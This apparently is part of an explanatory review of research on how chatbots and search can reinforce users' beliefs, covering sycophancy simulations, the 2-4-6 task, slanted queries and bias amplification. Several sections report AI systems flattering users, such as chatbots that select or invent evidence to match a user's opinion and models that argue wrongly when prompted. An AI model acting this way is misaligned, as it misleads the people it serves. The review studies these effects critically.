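Each person still grows more certain. Someone who keeps saying bread will typically hear about eight bread cases in ten reports, which raises her confidence in bread from 70% to 99.8%. Someone who keeps saying lunches will typically hear about seven lunch cases in ten and end up more than 99% sure of lunches. With enough reports, about 70 people become convinced of one explanation and 30 of the other, regardless of which is true.

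The result depends on the second step, where people state each theory in proportion to how strongly they believe it. If all 100 named their favourite theory, they would all say bread, and the first round of reports would raise the average to 77% even if bread were harmless. Users who always ask about their leading theory would therefore do worse than Batista and Griffiths's model predicts.

### The 2-4-6 task

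To test their theory, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason told people that 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" would typically try 8-10-12. The real rule was "increasing numbers", so 8-10-12 fitted, and the person became more confident in a guess that was too narrow.

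Psychologists call this the positive test strategy, which means looking for cases that should occur if your theory is true. It is often sensible. For example, looking near streams is a better way to find out whether a rare plant grows only there than searching everywhere else. But the strategy fails when the theory is narrower than the real rule, because every example that fits the theory also fits the rule. Only an example that doesn't fit the theory, such as 1-2-3, could reveal the mistake.

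In Batista and Griffiths's version, the chatbot chose the triples. They assigned each of 557 people recruited online to one of five versions of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. The hidden rule was that all three numbers were even. Participants saw 2-4-6 and then two more triples. After each triple, they guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be correct, from 0 to 100.

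One version presented random triples of even numbers. A second was instructed to pick triples that fitted the participant's latest guess, and a third to pick triples that broke it. Both could only pick triples that followed the real rule. The default version had no instructions on how to choose. The table shows how many participants found the rule and how their confidence changed from the first rating to the last.

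| Triples shown | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The fifth version had instructions to praise participants and make them feel clever, but none on choosing triples. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the share with the default chatbot. This suggests that the choice of examples, rather than the flattery, made people less likely to find the rule.

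People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as those using the default chatbot, a statistically significant difference. They also lost most of their confidence, since a triple like 40-6-18 rules out nearly every narrow theory. A triple chosen to disprove one guess may not rule out similar ones. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "going up by two" but not "going up by equal steps". This might be why participants who saw triples chosen to disprove their guesses did worse than the random group.

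The evidence is weakest for the theory's main comparison. Discovery did not differ significantly between triples that fitted the guess and triples that contradicted it (p = 0.14). The default chatbot did significantly worse than the version that contradicted guesses, but only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043).

Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the default chatbot behaved much like the one told to confirm guesses. They counted two groups' discovery rates as equivalent if they differed by less than 11.9 percentage points, which is a very loose standard when the rates were 5.9% and 8.4%. The default chatbot may also have offered triples like 8-10-12 because they resemble 2-4-6, regardless of what the participant had guessed.

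More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose triples fitted their guesses. If the people who left were the most frustrated, the random group's results look better than they should. But this probably can't explain the main gap. Even if 16% of the random group had also failed to give a final rule, and all of them would have been wrong, the group's discovery rate would still be about 25%.

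The experiment shows that selected examples can keep people confident in a wrong answer. It doesn't show whether trust grows, because Batista and Griffiths measured people's confidence in the rule rather than their trust in the chatbot. Two new triples are also too few to show a spiral.

### When the user suspects flattery

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, by Chandra and colleagues, simulates longer conversations. The simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true, such as "vaccines are safe", and initially gives it a 50% chance of being true. In each round she states an opinion, choosing each side with the probability she currently assigns to it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one of them.

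When the chatbot replies impartially, it picks one of the two at random and reports it accurately; when it replies sycophantically, it gives whatever most supports the opinion the user just stated, even if it has to invent it. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" whenever the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

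Each report multiplies the odds by 1.5, up or down, so reaching 99% confidence in the false claim takes 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones. This happens by bad luck in fewer than 1% of conversations with an impartial chatbot, but in half of those with a fully sycophantic one, because the user's early opinions are effectively random and the chatbot then reinforces whichever side gets ahead.

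The researchers also simulated a chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused fewer spirals at every setting, so false information alone does not account for the effect.

They then tried two remedies. One limited the chatbot to true evidence, and the other made the user aware that it might be sycophantic. An aware user starts with no idea how sycophantic the chatbot is and revises her estimate after every reply. The table shows where spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

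| User | Chatbot may invent evidence | Chatbot reports only true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of sycophancy | From 10% sycophantic replies upwards | From 10% upwards, but less often |
| Aware of sycophancy | From 10% to 50%, and far less often | From 20% upwards, but less often than for unaware users |

True evidence can still mislead because the chatbot chooses which piece to report. Each of the two pieces has a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way, so at least one does in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6²). In those rounds, a sycophantic chatbot can use true evidence to support a false opinion.

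Awareness helps most against extreme sycophancy. When more than about half of the replies are sycophantic, the aware user notices that the evidence follows her own opinions and stops relying on it. At lower rates, the replies are useful often enough that she keeps learning from them, and by chance she sometimes spirals into a false belief. Among aware users, a chatbot limited to true evidence caused more spirals than one that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is because selective evidence is harder to detect than invented evidence.

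But "ideal Bayesian" covers two very different users here. The one who spirals half the time is wrongly certain that the chatbot is impartial, much like Ruth when she took hers for an independent adviser. UNU's *the echo chamber in your pocket*, a popular account of the study, instead describes an ideal Bayesian as someone who "should be immune to manipulation".

Probability theory limits how often sycophancy can mislead a user who is aware of it. If she starts at even odds and correctly understands how the evidence arises, she can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most one of every 99 conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. Sycophancy has a real but small effect on such a user. It is unclear how many people are like her, since some who notice sycophancy become sceptical and others accept it.

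In both versions, the user's belief grows through the opinions she feeds back to the chatbot, but her trust does not reinforce itself. The unaware user trusts the chatbot completely throughout, while the aware user trusts it less the more sycophantic it proves to be.

In real conversations, users and chatbots may also reinforce each other's delusional statements. Mehta and colleagues analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had developed delusions while using chatbots, many of whom came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A statistical model fitted the logs much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user's messages. Users' delusional messages had a stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than the chatbot's had on users, but the chatbot's effect lasted longer.

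The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Chandra and colleagues' simulation leaves out this influence because its chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion. The simulation may therefore understate how long a real chatbot would keep supporting a false belief. The order of messages is not enough to prove that the chatbots caused the delusions, and people who sought help because of a chatbot are not typical users.

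### What confirmation bias adds

In the models above, the user is unbiased and is mistaken only about the chatbot, so an honest chatbot would end the problem. A biased user can go wrong even with an honest chatbot, because she checks its answers against her own faulty judgement.

Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, worked out how large this error can become. Their model concerns news sources rather than AI. People never learn the true answers, so they judge each source by how closely its reports match their own reasoning, which they wrongly assume to be unbiased. In the simplest version, their trust settles at:

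trust = source's accuracy + (user's bias × source's bias) / accuracy of the user's own reasoning

Accuracy is the correlation with the truth, and bias is the correlation with a political leaning. Suppose a user's reasoning has an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.1. Her trust in a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6 is 0.6. Her trust in a source that shares her leaning, with an accuracy of 0.3 and a bias of 0.7, is 0.3 + (0.1 × 0.7)/0.2, or 0.65, so she trusts it more than the neutral source even though it is half as accurate.

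A small bias matters because a person judging a source divides its agreement with her by her own accuracy. If she knows her judgement is poor, she expects even an excellent source to match it only loosely, so she takes a slight match as strong evidence that the source is accurate. Gentzkow and colleagues also find that seeing sources from both sides does not always help, since she judges all of them by the same faulty standard.

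The same thing can happen to Ruth if she feels 80% sure of her claims but only half of them are true. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time will agree with her only half the time. After five agreements and five disagreements, her confidence that it is reliable falls from 50% to about 21%, even though it is reliable.

Bias can also lead someone to trust a bad adviser. Suppose Ruth's confidence is justified but the chatbot answers by coin flip. Five agreements and five disagreements should again lower her trust to 21%, this time correctly. If she gives each disagreement only half its proper weight (by taking the square root of its likelihood ratio), her trust rises to 58% instead. Her trust can grow even when the chatbot doesn't always agree with her, because she discounts the disagreements that should lower it.

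Pescetelli and Yeung found some evidence of a bias like this. When participants heard a tone after their mistakes, they could learn which advisers were accurate, and accuracy became the main influence on their trust. But among equally accurate advisers, they still placed more trust in those who agreed with them more often. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest confirmation bias as a possible reason, though their experiment did not test for it.

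It is less clear how a user's bias and a chatbot's sycophancy combine. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models their combined effect as a feedback strength, a, which is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's liking for flattery. In the simplest case, the outcome also depends on r, which measures how strongly the user's views drift back to neutral on their own. A small initial leaning fades if a is below 2r, but if a is above 2r, it grows until it settles at a new level.

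Crossing that threshold does not always produce a delusion. With r = 0.5 the threshold is 1, and solving Ghosh and colleagues' equation gives a belief that settles at about 74% for a = 1.2 and about 90% for a = 2. Because the model multiplies the two strengths, a user with no liking for flattery cannot spiral. Ghosh and colleagues assume this without demonstrating it, and Chandra and colleagues' unaware user contradicts it. Ghosh and colleagues' values are also illustrative, so we cannot use the model to determine which side of the threshold real conversations fall on. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), ordinary chats slightly narrowed the gap in confidence between people leaning opposite ways, and only chats with a more sycophantic version of the AI widened it.

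## Do biased questions bring back confirming answers?

Search engines and chatbots usually give slanted answers to slanted questions, and those answers shift what people believe. But most questions people type are not slanted. An experiment that followed the whole sequence, from belief to question to answer and back to belief, found a small effect.

### How a question selects its answer

Suppose the web holds 100 good pages on caffeine, half about its risks and half about its benefits. Someone who searches for "caffeine health risks" will see ten pages on risks, and someone who searches for "caffeine health benefits" will see ten on benefits. Every page may be accurate. The results differ only because the queries differ, since the search engine doesn't tailor results to either user's beliefs or history.

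Searching for risks is an example of the positive test strategy, which means looking for cases that fit a hypothesis. Such a search turns up risks whatever the overall balance of evidence, and it misleads people who forget this. The likelihood ratio is again close to 1, so finding ten pages on risks should barely change anyone's mind.

Ruth's question about gluten has the same effect on a chatbot. A direct answer will list the ways gluten can cause bloating, even if developers trained the model never to flatter.

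### How often people slant their questions

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies, 14 of them preregistered, with 9,906 participants in total. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics and wrote a search query for each. An assistant who did not know the hypotheses rated which way each query leaned, and any query rated off the midpoint counted as slanted.

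In six further studies, researchers randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google with one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". The last column of the table shows how far apart the two groups' beliefs were afterwards, in standard deviations.

| Topic | Slanted queries | Correlation between belief and slant | Gap after opposite Google searches |
|---|---|---|---|
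| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 |
| Caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 |
| Bitcoin | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 |

People's beliefs weakly predicted the slant of their queries. The highest correlation in the table was 0.24, so beliefs accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in slant. The link was stronger (0.34) when another 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, which is closer to Ruth's situation.

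In the four studies that report why people chose their queries, only 5% to 11% said they were looking for confirmation, and the results held when these people were excluded. Some people may not recognise or admit the motive. But the low percentages also fit Nickerson's view that confirmation bias mostly operates without people realising it.

### How far the answers move beliefs

Leung and Urminsky assigned the opposite queries at random, so the gaps in the table reflect the searches rather than what people believed beforehand. The wording of a query might still have hinted at the "right" response. To check, they showed 251 people the same balanced results on caffeine but led different groups to think the results came from different queries. The groups' beliefs did not differ, so the content of the results seems to have caused the gaps.

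Chatbot answers had a similar effect. The researchers showed 774 people an answer that ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, gave to one of the slanted queries. On gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, the views of people shown answers to opposite queries differed by about half a standard deviation, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. The gap was smaller than with Google for nuclear energy but larger for crime, so the studies don't clearly show that either kind of system is more persuasive.

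A slanted search can also change what people do. In a laboratory study of 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink over a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who searched for its risks.

Most of these comparisons are between opposite slants, which makes the effect look larger than comparing a slanted answer with no answer would. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, included a group that saw no AI summary. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages on debated health issues, some with an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Each kind of summary shifted attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with no summary.

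Xu and colleagues found that summaries stressing benefits changed attitudes more among people who already trusted AI. A loop between trust and belief would require this pattern. But they measured trust without changing it, and they did not find the same pattern in attitudes when summaries stressed harms.

### From belief to question and back

To test the full sequence, Leung and Urminsky asked 751 people for their views on caffeine and had each of them write a query. Half then searched Google with their own query, and half with "caffeine health benefits and risks". People whose views started one point apart ended up 0.64 of a point apart on average if they used their own queries, and 0.55 of a point apart if they used the balanced one. The difference was significant (p = 0.029), so people's own queries helped preserve their initial beliefs.

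However, the gap shrank in both groups. Some of the shrinkage is probably noise, because people's ratings vary from one moment to the next, but there is no sign in the figures that searching pushed people's beliefs further apart. Leung and Urminsky therefore describe narrow searching as limiting how far people update their beliefs. Slowing correction in this way is a weaker effect than strengthening the original belief.

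The part of the effect that ran through the query was also small. The researchers estimate that someone who started one point more favourable to caffeine ended up 0.045 of a point more favourable because of how their query leaned. If that held for one person over repeated searches, g (the fraction of each round's increase that carries into the next) would be about 0.045, and the loop would add only 5% to the initial increase. This rough estimate comes from one topic on which few people hold strong views, and it leaves out any growth in trust, but it is well below 1, the value at which a belief would keep growing.

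Older research on web search also found that biased searching does not always strengthen a belief. In *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior*, participants' beliefs changed little over a search task, whether or not the researchers had induced a bias. In *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, searching reduced belief in misinformation on average, even among people who were inclined to believe it and were told to look for confirmation, but it also worsened participants' feelings towards South Korea and Koreans living in Japan.

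### Do chatbots draw out more biased questions?

People may reveal more of their opinions in conversation than in a search box. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) ran an early direct test with 115 Americans. Each participant researched one of three disputed policies (universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities, or student debt relief), made at least three queries and wrote a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a neutral chatbot, with or without references. For each topic, all the systems drew on the same 47 documents.

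In a second study, 148 more people used chatbots designed to reinforce or challenge their existing view. The researchers compared them with the 75 people who had used the neutral chatbots in the first study, for a total of 223 (the paper's introduction gives 213).

In the table, query bias is the share of a person's queries that favoured their own view minus the share that opposed it. Essay bias is the same measure for the sentences in their essay. Attitude change is movement towards the person's original side on a six-point scale. The last column shows how much more people agreed with a new article on their own side than with one on the other side.

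| System | Query bias | Attitude change | Essay bias | Preference for agreeable article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1.5% | +0.03 | 35% | 0.80 |
| Neutral chatbot | 15.0% | +0.08 | 35% | 1.79 |
| Neutral chatbot with references | 16.2% | −0.08 | 35% | 1.89 |
| Reinforcing chatbot | 42.9% | +0.27 | 52% | 2.44 |
| Challenging chatbot | 12.3% | +0.08 | 16% | 1.51 |

Neutral chatbots drew out more biased queries than web search did, and the difference was significant. People made about three and a half queries each, so a bias of 15% amounts to roughly one extra confirming query for every two people. References made no difference, perhaps because people clicked on fewer than one per session.

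But web searchers, unlike chatbot users, could choose which links to open. They opened an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that did not, and the measure of query bias doesn't count these choices. Short keywords also hide a person's leaning, since "sanctuary cities funding" looks neutral whatever the person hopes to find. Chatbot queries may therefore show more bias partly because web searchers express some of theirs through clicks.

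The evidence that neutral chatbots polarised people is much weaker. Neither attitude change (p = 0.60) nor the essays (p = 0.998) differed significantly between the three systems. Sharma and colleagues base their claim of polarisation mainly on the two new articles, where chatbot users preferred the one that matched their views by a wider margin. This result shows a preference for like-minded text rather than a change of opinion, and it comes from groups of about 40 people.

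The reinforcing chatbot provides better evidence for a loop. It nearly tripled query bias, which suggests that agreeable answers lead to more one-sided questions. But those questions don't necessarily reflect a stronger belief. One participant, who wrote "Yeah, give me that information please" before asking for arguments in favour of sanctuary cities, may have been accepting the chatbot's offer.

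People's attitudes also moved slightly further towards their original side with the reinforcing chatbot than with the neutral ones, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.053). This comparison was not fully randomised either, because the neutral group came from the earlier study. People did not rate the reinforcing chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral ones, but they did notice the bias of the chatbot that challenged them. That chatbot made essays somewhat more balanced but had no significant effect on queries or attitudes.

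These systems are now old. The chatbots used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and could only search the researchers' small collection of documents.

### How newer models handle a leaning question

*Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano, on 160 prompts covering ten topics. Every prompt stated a belief and asked a yes-or-no question about it. Half also told the model to focus on evidence that supported or challenged the belief. The researchers balanced the prompts so that a model whose answers didn't depend on the framing would match it 50% of the time.

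With explicit instructions, the models' answers matched the framing 63% to 84% of the time, depending on the topic. For the claim that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, the figure was 75%, so the models gave the wrong answer at least half the time when the instruction favoured it. Some justified that answer by citing the geometry of curved surfaces. When the prompt merely stated a belief, the figure ranged from 43% to 57% and was significantly above 50% on only four of the ten topics. Setting the models to reason for longer made no difference.

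These models seldom changed their verdict just because a user held an opinion. The results for explicit instructions are harder to interpret, because a model that answers "no" after being told to challenge a claim may only be doing what the user asked. Yes-or-no verdicts also don't measure the kind of slant found in the caffeine studies, which came from the facts an answer included. A chatbot could give Ruth the right verdict on gluten and still fill three paragraphs with reasons to suspect gluten.

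AI agents that search the web add another step, because they write their own queries based on the user's question. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested agents on questions about fictional people and events, so the models could not answer from memory. In some cases the user added a wrong guess and asked the agent to check it.

The wrong guess lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and by 43.5 for GPT-5.6 Luna, mainly because documents supporting the right answer appeared in their search results much less often. Searches meant to check the guess included the guessed name, so the keyword search returned pages containing that name. Four other models lost between 15 and 34 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss, so the problem is avoidable. The losses may be smaller on the real web,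 because the test used very short documents and a search tool that matched only words.

### Different systems, different answers

The choice of system can also affect what a person sees. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, ran 11,000 real Google queries through five systems, including ordinary Google search, Google's AI Overviews, and an OpenAI model with and without web search. They compared the 100 websites that the OpenAI model cited most with the 100 that appeared most in Google's results. Of all the sites on either list, 25% (about 40 sites) were on both.

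The AI answers also sounded more certain when they drew on the web. The OpenAI model used tentative words such as "perhaps" 40% less often with search than without it, and AI Overviews used them even less. AI Overviews also made less use of the negative sources they cited than of their other sources.

The "bubbles" in the title are differences between systems. Huang and colleagues did not test slanted questions or personalisation, and their study had no human participants. Differences between systems could still contribute to selective exposure if people choose a system for its leaning, as most liberals and conservatives did when He and colleagues offered them a choice of fact-checking chatbots.

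Confident answers may discourage people from checking. In *The Chat-Chamber Effect* (Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos, 2025), 114 people in India and Ireland used either ChatGPT or Google to look up openly LGBTQIA+ elected politicians. In India, 3 of the 25 ChatGPT users answered the first question correctly, compared with 24 of the 25 Google users. Few of the people interviewed later had checked ChatGPT's answers. One believed a false claim that India's parliament had four such members, because the claim fitted the growing acceptance they saw around them.

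Jacob and colleagues regard this as an echo chamber of one user and one chatbot. But another interviewee called what ChatGPT said about LGBTQIA+ politicians "a surprising revelation" and passed it on to friends. Accepting a surprising answer looks more like general overtrust than selective trust, but the study can't separate the two because it didn't measure beliefs beforehand. It also used GPT-3.5, which invented names, and a current chatbot with web search would be less likely to do that.

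### When the system broadens its answer

People did little to correct the slant. When Leung and Urminsky had some participants search a second time, the participants' final beliefs followed their initial ones at least as closely as after a single search, though only 130 people took part. In another study, people were asked before searching to consider how the opposite query might have changed their beliefs. This roughly halved the gap in beliefs between those who searched for caffeine's risks and those who searched for its benefits, from 1.67 points to 0.87.

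Changing the system worked better. The researchers had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental ability. One version gave the most relevant answer it could, and the other covered pros, cons and several perspectives in the same number of words. People who got the broad answer were 0.58 points more positive about how ageing affects thinking, and found the answer no less useful or relevant. Broader search results also changed beliefs about ageing and caffeine, and people rated them no lower.

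These studies compared average beliefs, so they show that broader answers can change minds, but not that people with opposing views moved closer together. One caffeine result suggests that the change may instead have come from Google returning mostly negative information about caffeine, even for neutral queries. People who saw results for their own queries ended up about as negative as those who saw results for "caffeine health risks", although most caffeine queries in the earlier study were neutral. Mostly negative information would push everyone in the same direction, whatever they believed before.

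A balanced answer can still be inaccurate. If some mental abilities do decline with age, a chatbot instructed to give both sides could leave people too optimistic. Leung and Urminsky acknowledge a related risk, that broader results could expose some users to more misinformation on topics where it is common.

Some systems already broaden questions without telling the user. Leung and Urminsky found that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into a search for "nuclear energy pros and cons". Bing did not do this consistently, and slanted questions about caffeine still led to different beliefs.

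Telling an AI agent to look for opposing evidence can also make it less accurate. When Xiao and Yu added this instruction, accuracy after a wrong guess rose by 30 points for the model GLM-5 but fell by 10.5 points for another, MiniMax M2.5. MiniMax gave more wrong answers even though it opened documents supporting the right answer more often than before.

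## Does AI amplify human bias more than other people do?

AI amplified human bias more than other people did in the best-known test, but that test compared AI with human advisers on only one main task. For *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran a series of experiments with 1,401 people. They concluded that AI systems exaggerate small errors in human judgement, that people then learn the exaggerated errors, and that the effect is stronger than when people learn from each other.

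The AI systems in these experiments gave everyone the same answers, whereas Ruth's chatbot flattered her by fitting its answers to her theory about bread. The systems' bias came from training data or from the researchers' design, and it could pass to people who did not already share it.

### From people to AI and back

The main experiment showed people twelve faces for half a second, each somewhere between sad and happy. They had to say whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, so anyone who answered "sad" more than half the time had a bias. The experiment had three levels:

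1. Fifty people judged 100 arrays each and answered "sad" 53% of the time.
2. The researchers trained a neural network, of a type commonly used to classify images, on those 5,000 answers. It answered "sad" for 65% of 300 new arrays.
3. Fifty new people judged 150 arrays alone and then 300 with the network. For each of the 300, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own.

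The relevant measure at the third level was the answer people gave before they saw the network's. They could not have copied the network's answer for that array, so any change had to come from what they had learned on earlier ones. Working alone, these people answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network, they averaged 56.3%, rising from 50.7% in the first block of 50 arrays to 61.4% in the last.

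In a parallel experiment, 50 people took the network's place. They saw 100 of the original answers and then judged ten new arrays alone. They answered "sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate among the people they had learned from. Another 50 people then received these answers as advice. Their rate of "sad" answers barely changed, from 50.6% to 51.5%, and did not rise over time.

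People also tended to lose the bias with practice. The original group answered "sad" for 56.7% of arrays in the first block but only 51.9% afterwards. The people who later worked with the network also started with a slight bias, but it disappeared before they saw any advice. The network therefore brought back a bias they had already lost.

### Why the network exaggerated the bias

When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on the correct answers, it judged 96% of new arrays correctly and showed almost no bias, so it had no built-in preference for sadness. The exaggeration came from noise in the human answers, which were right only 63% of the time.

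Suppose, as an extreme case, that the training labels are random except that 53% of them are "sad". The faces then don't help predict the label, so the network can match the most labels by always answering "sad". This matches 53% of them, whereas answering "sad" at random for 53% of arrays would match only 50.2% (0.53² + 0.47²). Training favours the better match, so a bias of 3 percentage points in the labels becomes a bias of 50 points in the network.

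Glickman and Sharot checked this explanation by training the network on four sets of labels. Bias here means how many percentage points the share of "sad" answers is above 50%.

| Training labels | Correct labels | Bias in labels | Bias in network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
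| Random answers, 53% "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The same 3-point bias grew fivefold when the network learned from people's answers, but did not grow when it learned from nearly perfect ones. An invented example, tidier than the real answers, shows how a network can turn people's slight tendency on hard cases into a fixed rule. In this example, 70 of 100 arrays are clear and everyone judges them correctly, which gives 35 "sad" answers. The other 30 are hard to read, and people call 18 of them "sad", for a total of 53. A network that always chooses the likelier label will call all 30 hard arrays "sad", for a total of 65.

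People can produce the same effect by voting. If 51 people each have a 53% chance of answering "sad" to an unreadable array, and decide independently, the majority will say "sad" about 67% of the time. With 1,001 people, it will about 97% of the time. The human experiment passed on individual answers without a vote, so it compared a network that had pooled thousands of opinions with people who each gave their own.

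An AI system could also avoid the problem by reporting its uncertainty. In the random case, "53% likely to be sad" would summarize the labels accurately without amplifying anything. The exaggeration appears when the system has to turn that 53% into a single answer.

### The advice and its label

People may have learned more from the network because its answers differed from people's or because they believed AI was good at the task. To separate these explanations, Glickman and Sharot told another group of 50 that the network's answers came from a person, and one more group that people's answers came from an AI. The table compares all four groups. Learned bias is the rise in "sad" answers above each group's baseline, averaged over the 300 arrays.

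| Real source of advice | What participants believed | Learned bias | Answers changed after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| Network | A person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | A person | 0.9 points | 11% |

Whether the advice really came from AI or from other people had a significant effect on learned bias overall, while the label it was given affected how the bias changed over time. The label had a far larger effect than the real source on whether people changed an answer after a disagreement. People deferred to advice labeled as AI about a third of the time, even when it came from other people.

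Glickman and Sharot attribute the learned bias mainly to the AI's answers being less noisy than human ones and so easier to learn from. But the network's answers also contained about three times as much bias as the human advisers' answers (15 points compared with 5). As a share of the bias in the advice, people absorbed more when they thought they were dealing with an AI, whether the advice came from the network or from humans. Those who thought they were dealing with an AI absorbed 42% of the network's bias, compared with 25% for those who thought they were dealing with a person. For the human advisers' bias, the figures were 52% and 18%.

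On this rough calculation, the label determined what share of an adviser's bias people took on, and they took on more from the network mainly because it was more biased. The percentages are very uncertain, because each group had only 50 people and the human advisers' bias was small. Still, they suggest that a person as biased as the network, with the same reputation for accuracy, might have been just as harmful.

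The researchers also created the human adviser by combining six answers from each of 50 people, though participants thought they were seeing the answers of one person who had already done the task. A real colleague with a consistent habit of seeing sadness would probably be easier to learn from than this mixture.

These results look more like automation bias than selective trust. Participants had no theory about the faces to defend, and they often changed their answer when the AI disagreed. In a separate test without an adviser, people changed only 4% of their answers.

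Users also had some reason to defer to the network. It was right on 66% of arrays, slightly more often than the people whose answers had trained it. A user who followed it could therefore become slightly more accurate while also picking up its bias.

### Moving dots and financial managers

Two other experiments extended the result to different kinds of AI. In one, 120 people watched 100 dots move across a screen for a second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They completed 30 trials with each of three simple algorithms. One was always correct, one overestimated by 25 percentage points on average, and one made errors of about the same size in both directions.

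On each trial, participants gave an estimate and then decided how much weight the algorithm should have in a joint answer. They saw the algorithm's estimate only afterwards, so they had to judge it by its past performance. With the biased algorithm, their own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 when they had worked alone, an increase equal to about 8% of the algorithm's bias. A separate group of 50 people worked with the biased algorithm for five blocks. Their estimates shifted by an average of 5 points, and the shift grew over time.

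The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, and a group that used only this algorithm for five blocks improved by about 3.6 points. The same kind of learning can therefore spread good judgement as well as bad. People did not learn a bias from the noisy algorithm, whose errors were random but as large as the biased algorithm's.

Participants did not seem to notice how the biased algorithm was influencing them. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them most and rated the biased and noisy ones as about equally influential, even though only the biased one had shifted their estimates in one direction. Glickman and Sharot also report that the biased and accurate algorithms had equal influence, but this is harder to establish because it requires comparing a shift in one direction with a reduction in error.

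The last main experiment used Stable Diffusion, an AI system that generates images from text. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed White men. Participants saw six real faces at a time (a man and a woman from each of three racial groups) and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. Fifty of them then completed 100 trials, each showing three of the AI images for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task.

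The share of choices that went to White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group of 50 people who saw abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two changes differed by about 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 13). A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave the same result.

The control group shows that the images caused the change, but not that it mattered whether an AI made them. A magazine feature illustrated mostly with White men might have had the same effect. The dots experiment had no human adviser either, so the claim that AI has more influence than people depends mainly on the faces experiment.

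### Whether the loop closed

The faces experiment covers only the path from people to AI and back to people. Glickman and Sharot did not train a new network on the last group's answers, so the "snowball effect" in their summary is a prediction about what would happen next.

The bias could plausibly keep growing if people's answers were used to train the next network. It went from about 3 points in the original group to about 6 in the group that worked with the network. If each further round doubled the bias again, the carry-over between rounds, g, would be about 2, far above the level at which a loop sustains itself. But a developer would probably mix the new answers with older ones, and many of the people supplying the new answers would never have used the biased network. Either would slow the growth.

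The increase in bias also happened entirely inside the network. People who worked with it moved toward its rate of 65% "sad" answers but had not reached it even by the last block. If people always absorb only part of an AI's bias, the bias can grow through the feedback loop only when training adds more than people leave out. Whether it does depends on how noisy people's answers are, which varies by task.

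The researchers also didn't test whether people kept the bias after the experiment. People had lost their original lean towards "sad" within a few blocks, so they might lose the learned one just as quickly. Glickman and Sharot say this needs further research.

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that biased outputs shape people's decisions, that these decisions enter the data for the next model, and that bias compounds across model generations. Their commentary collects evidence that language models often show stronger biases than people do, and that many of these biases have grown in newer models. But neither finding shows that the extra bias came from people whom earlier models had influenced, because a model can be more biased than its predecessor for many other reasons.

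### Errors that outlast the AI

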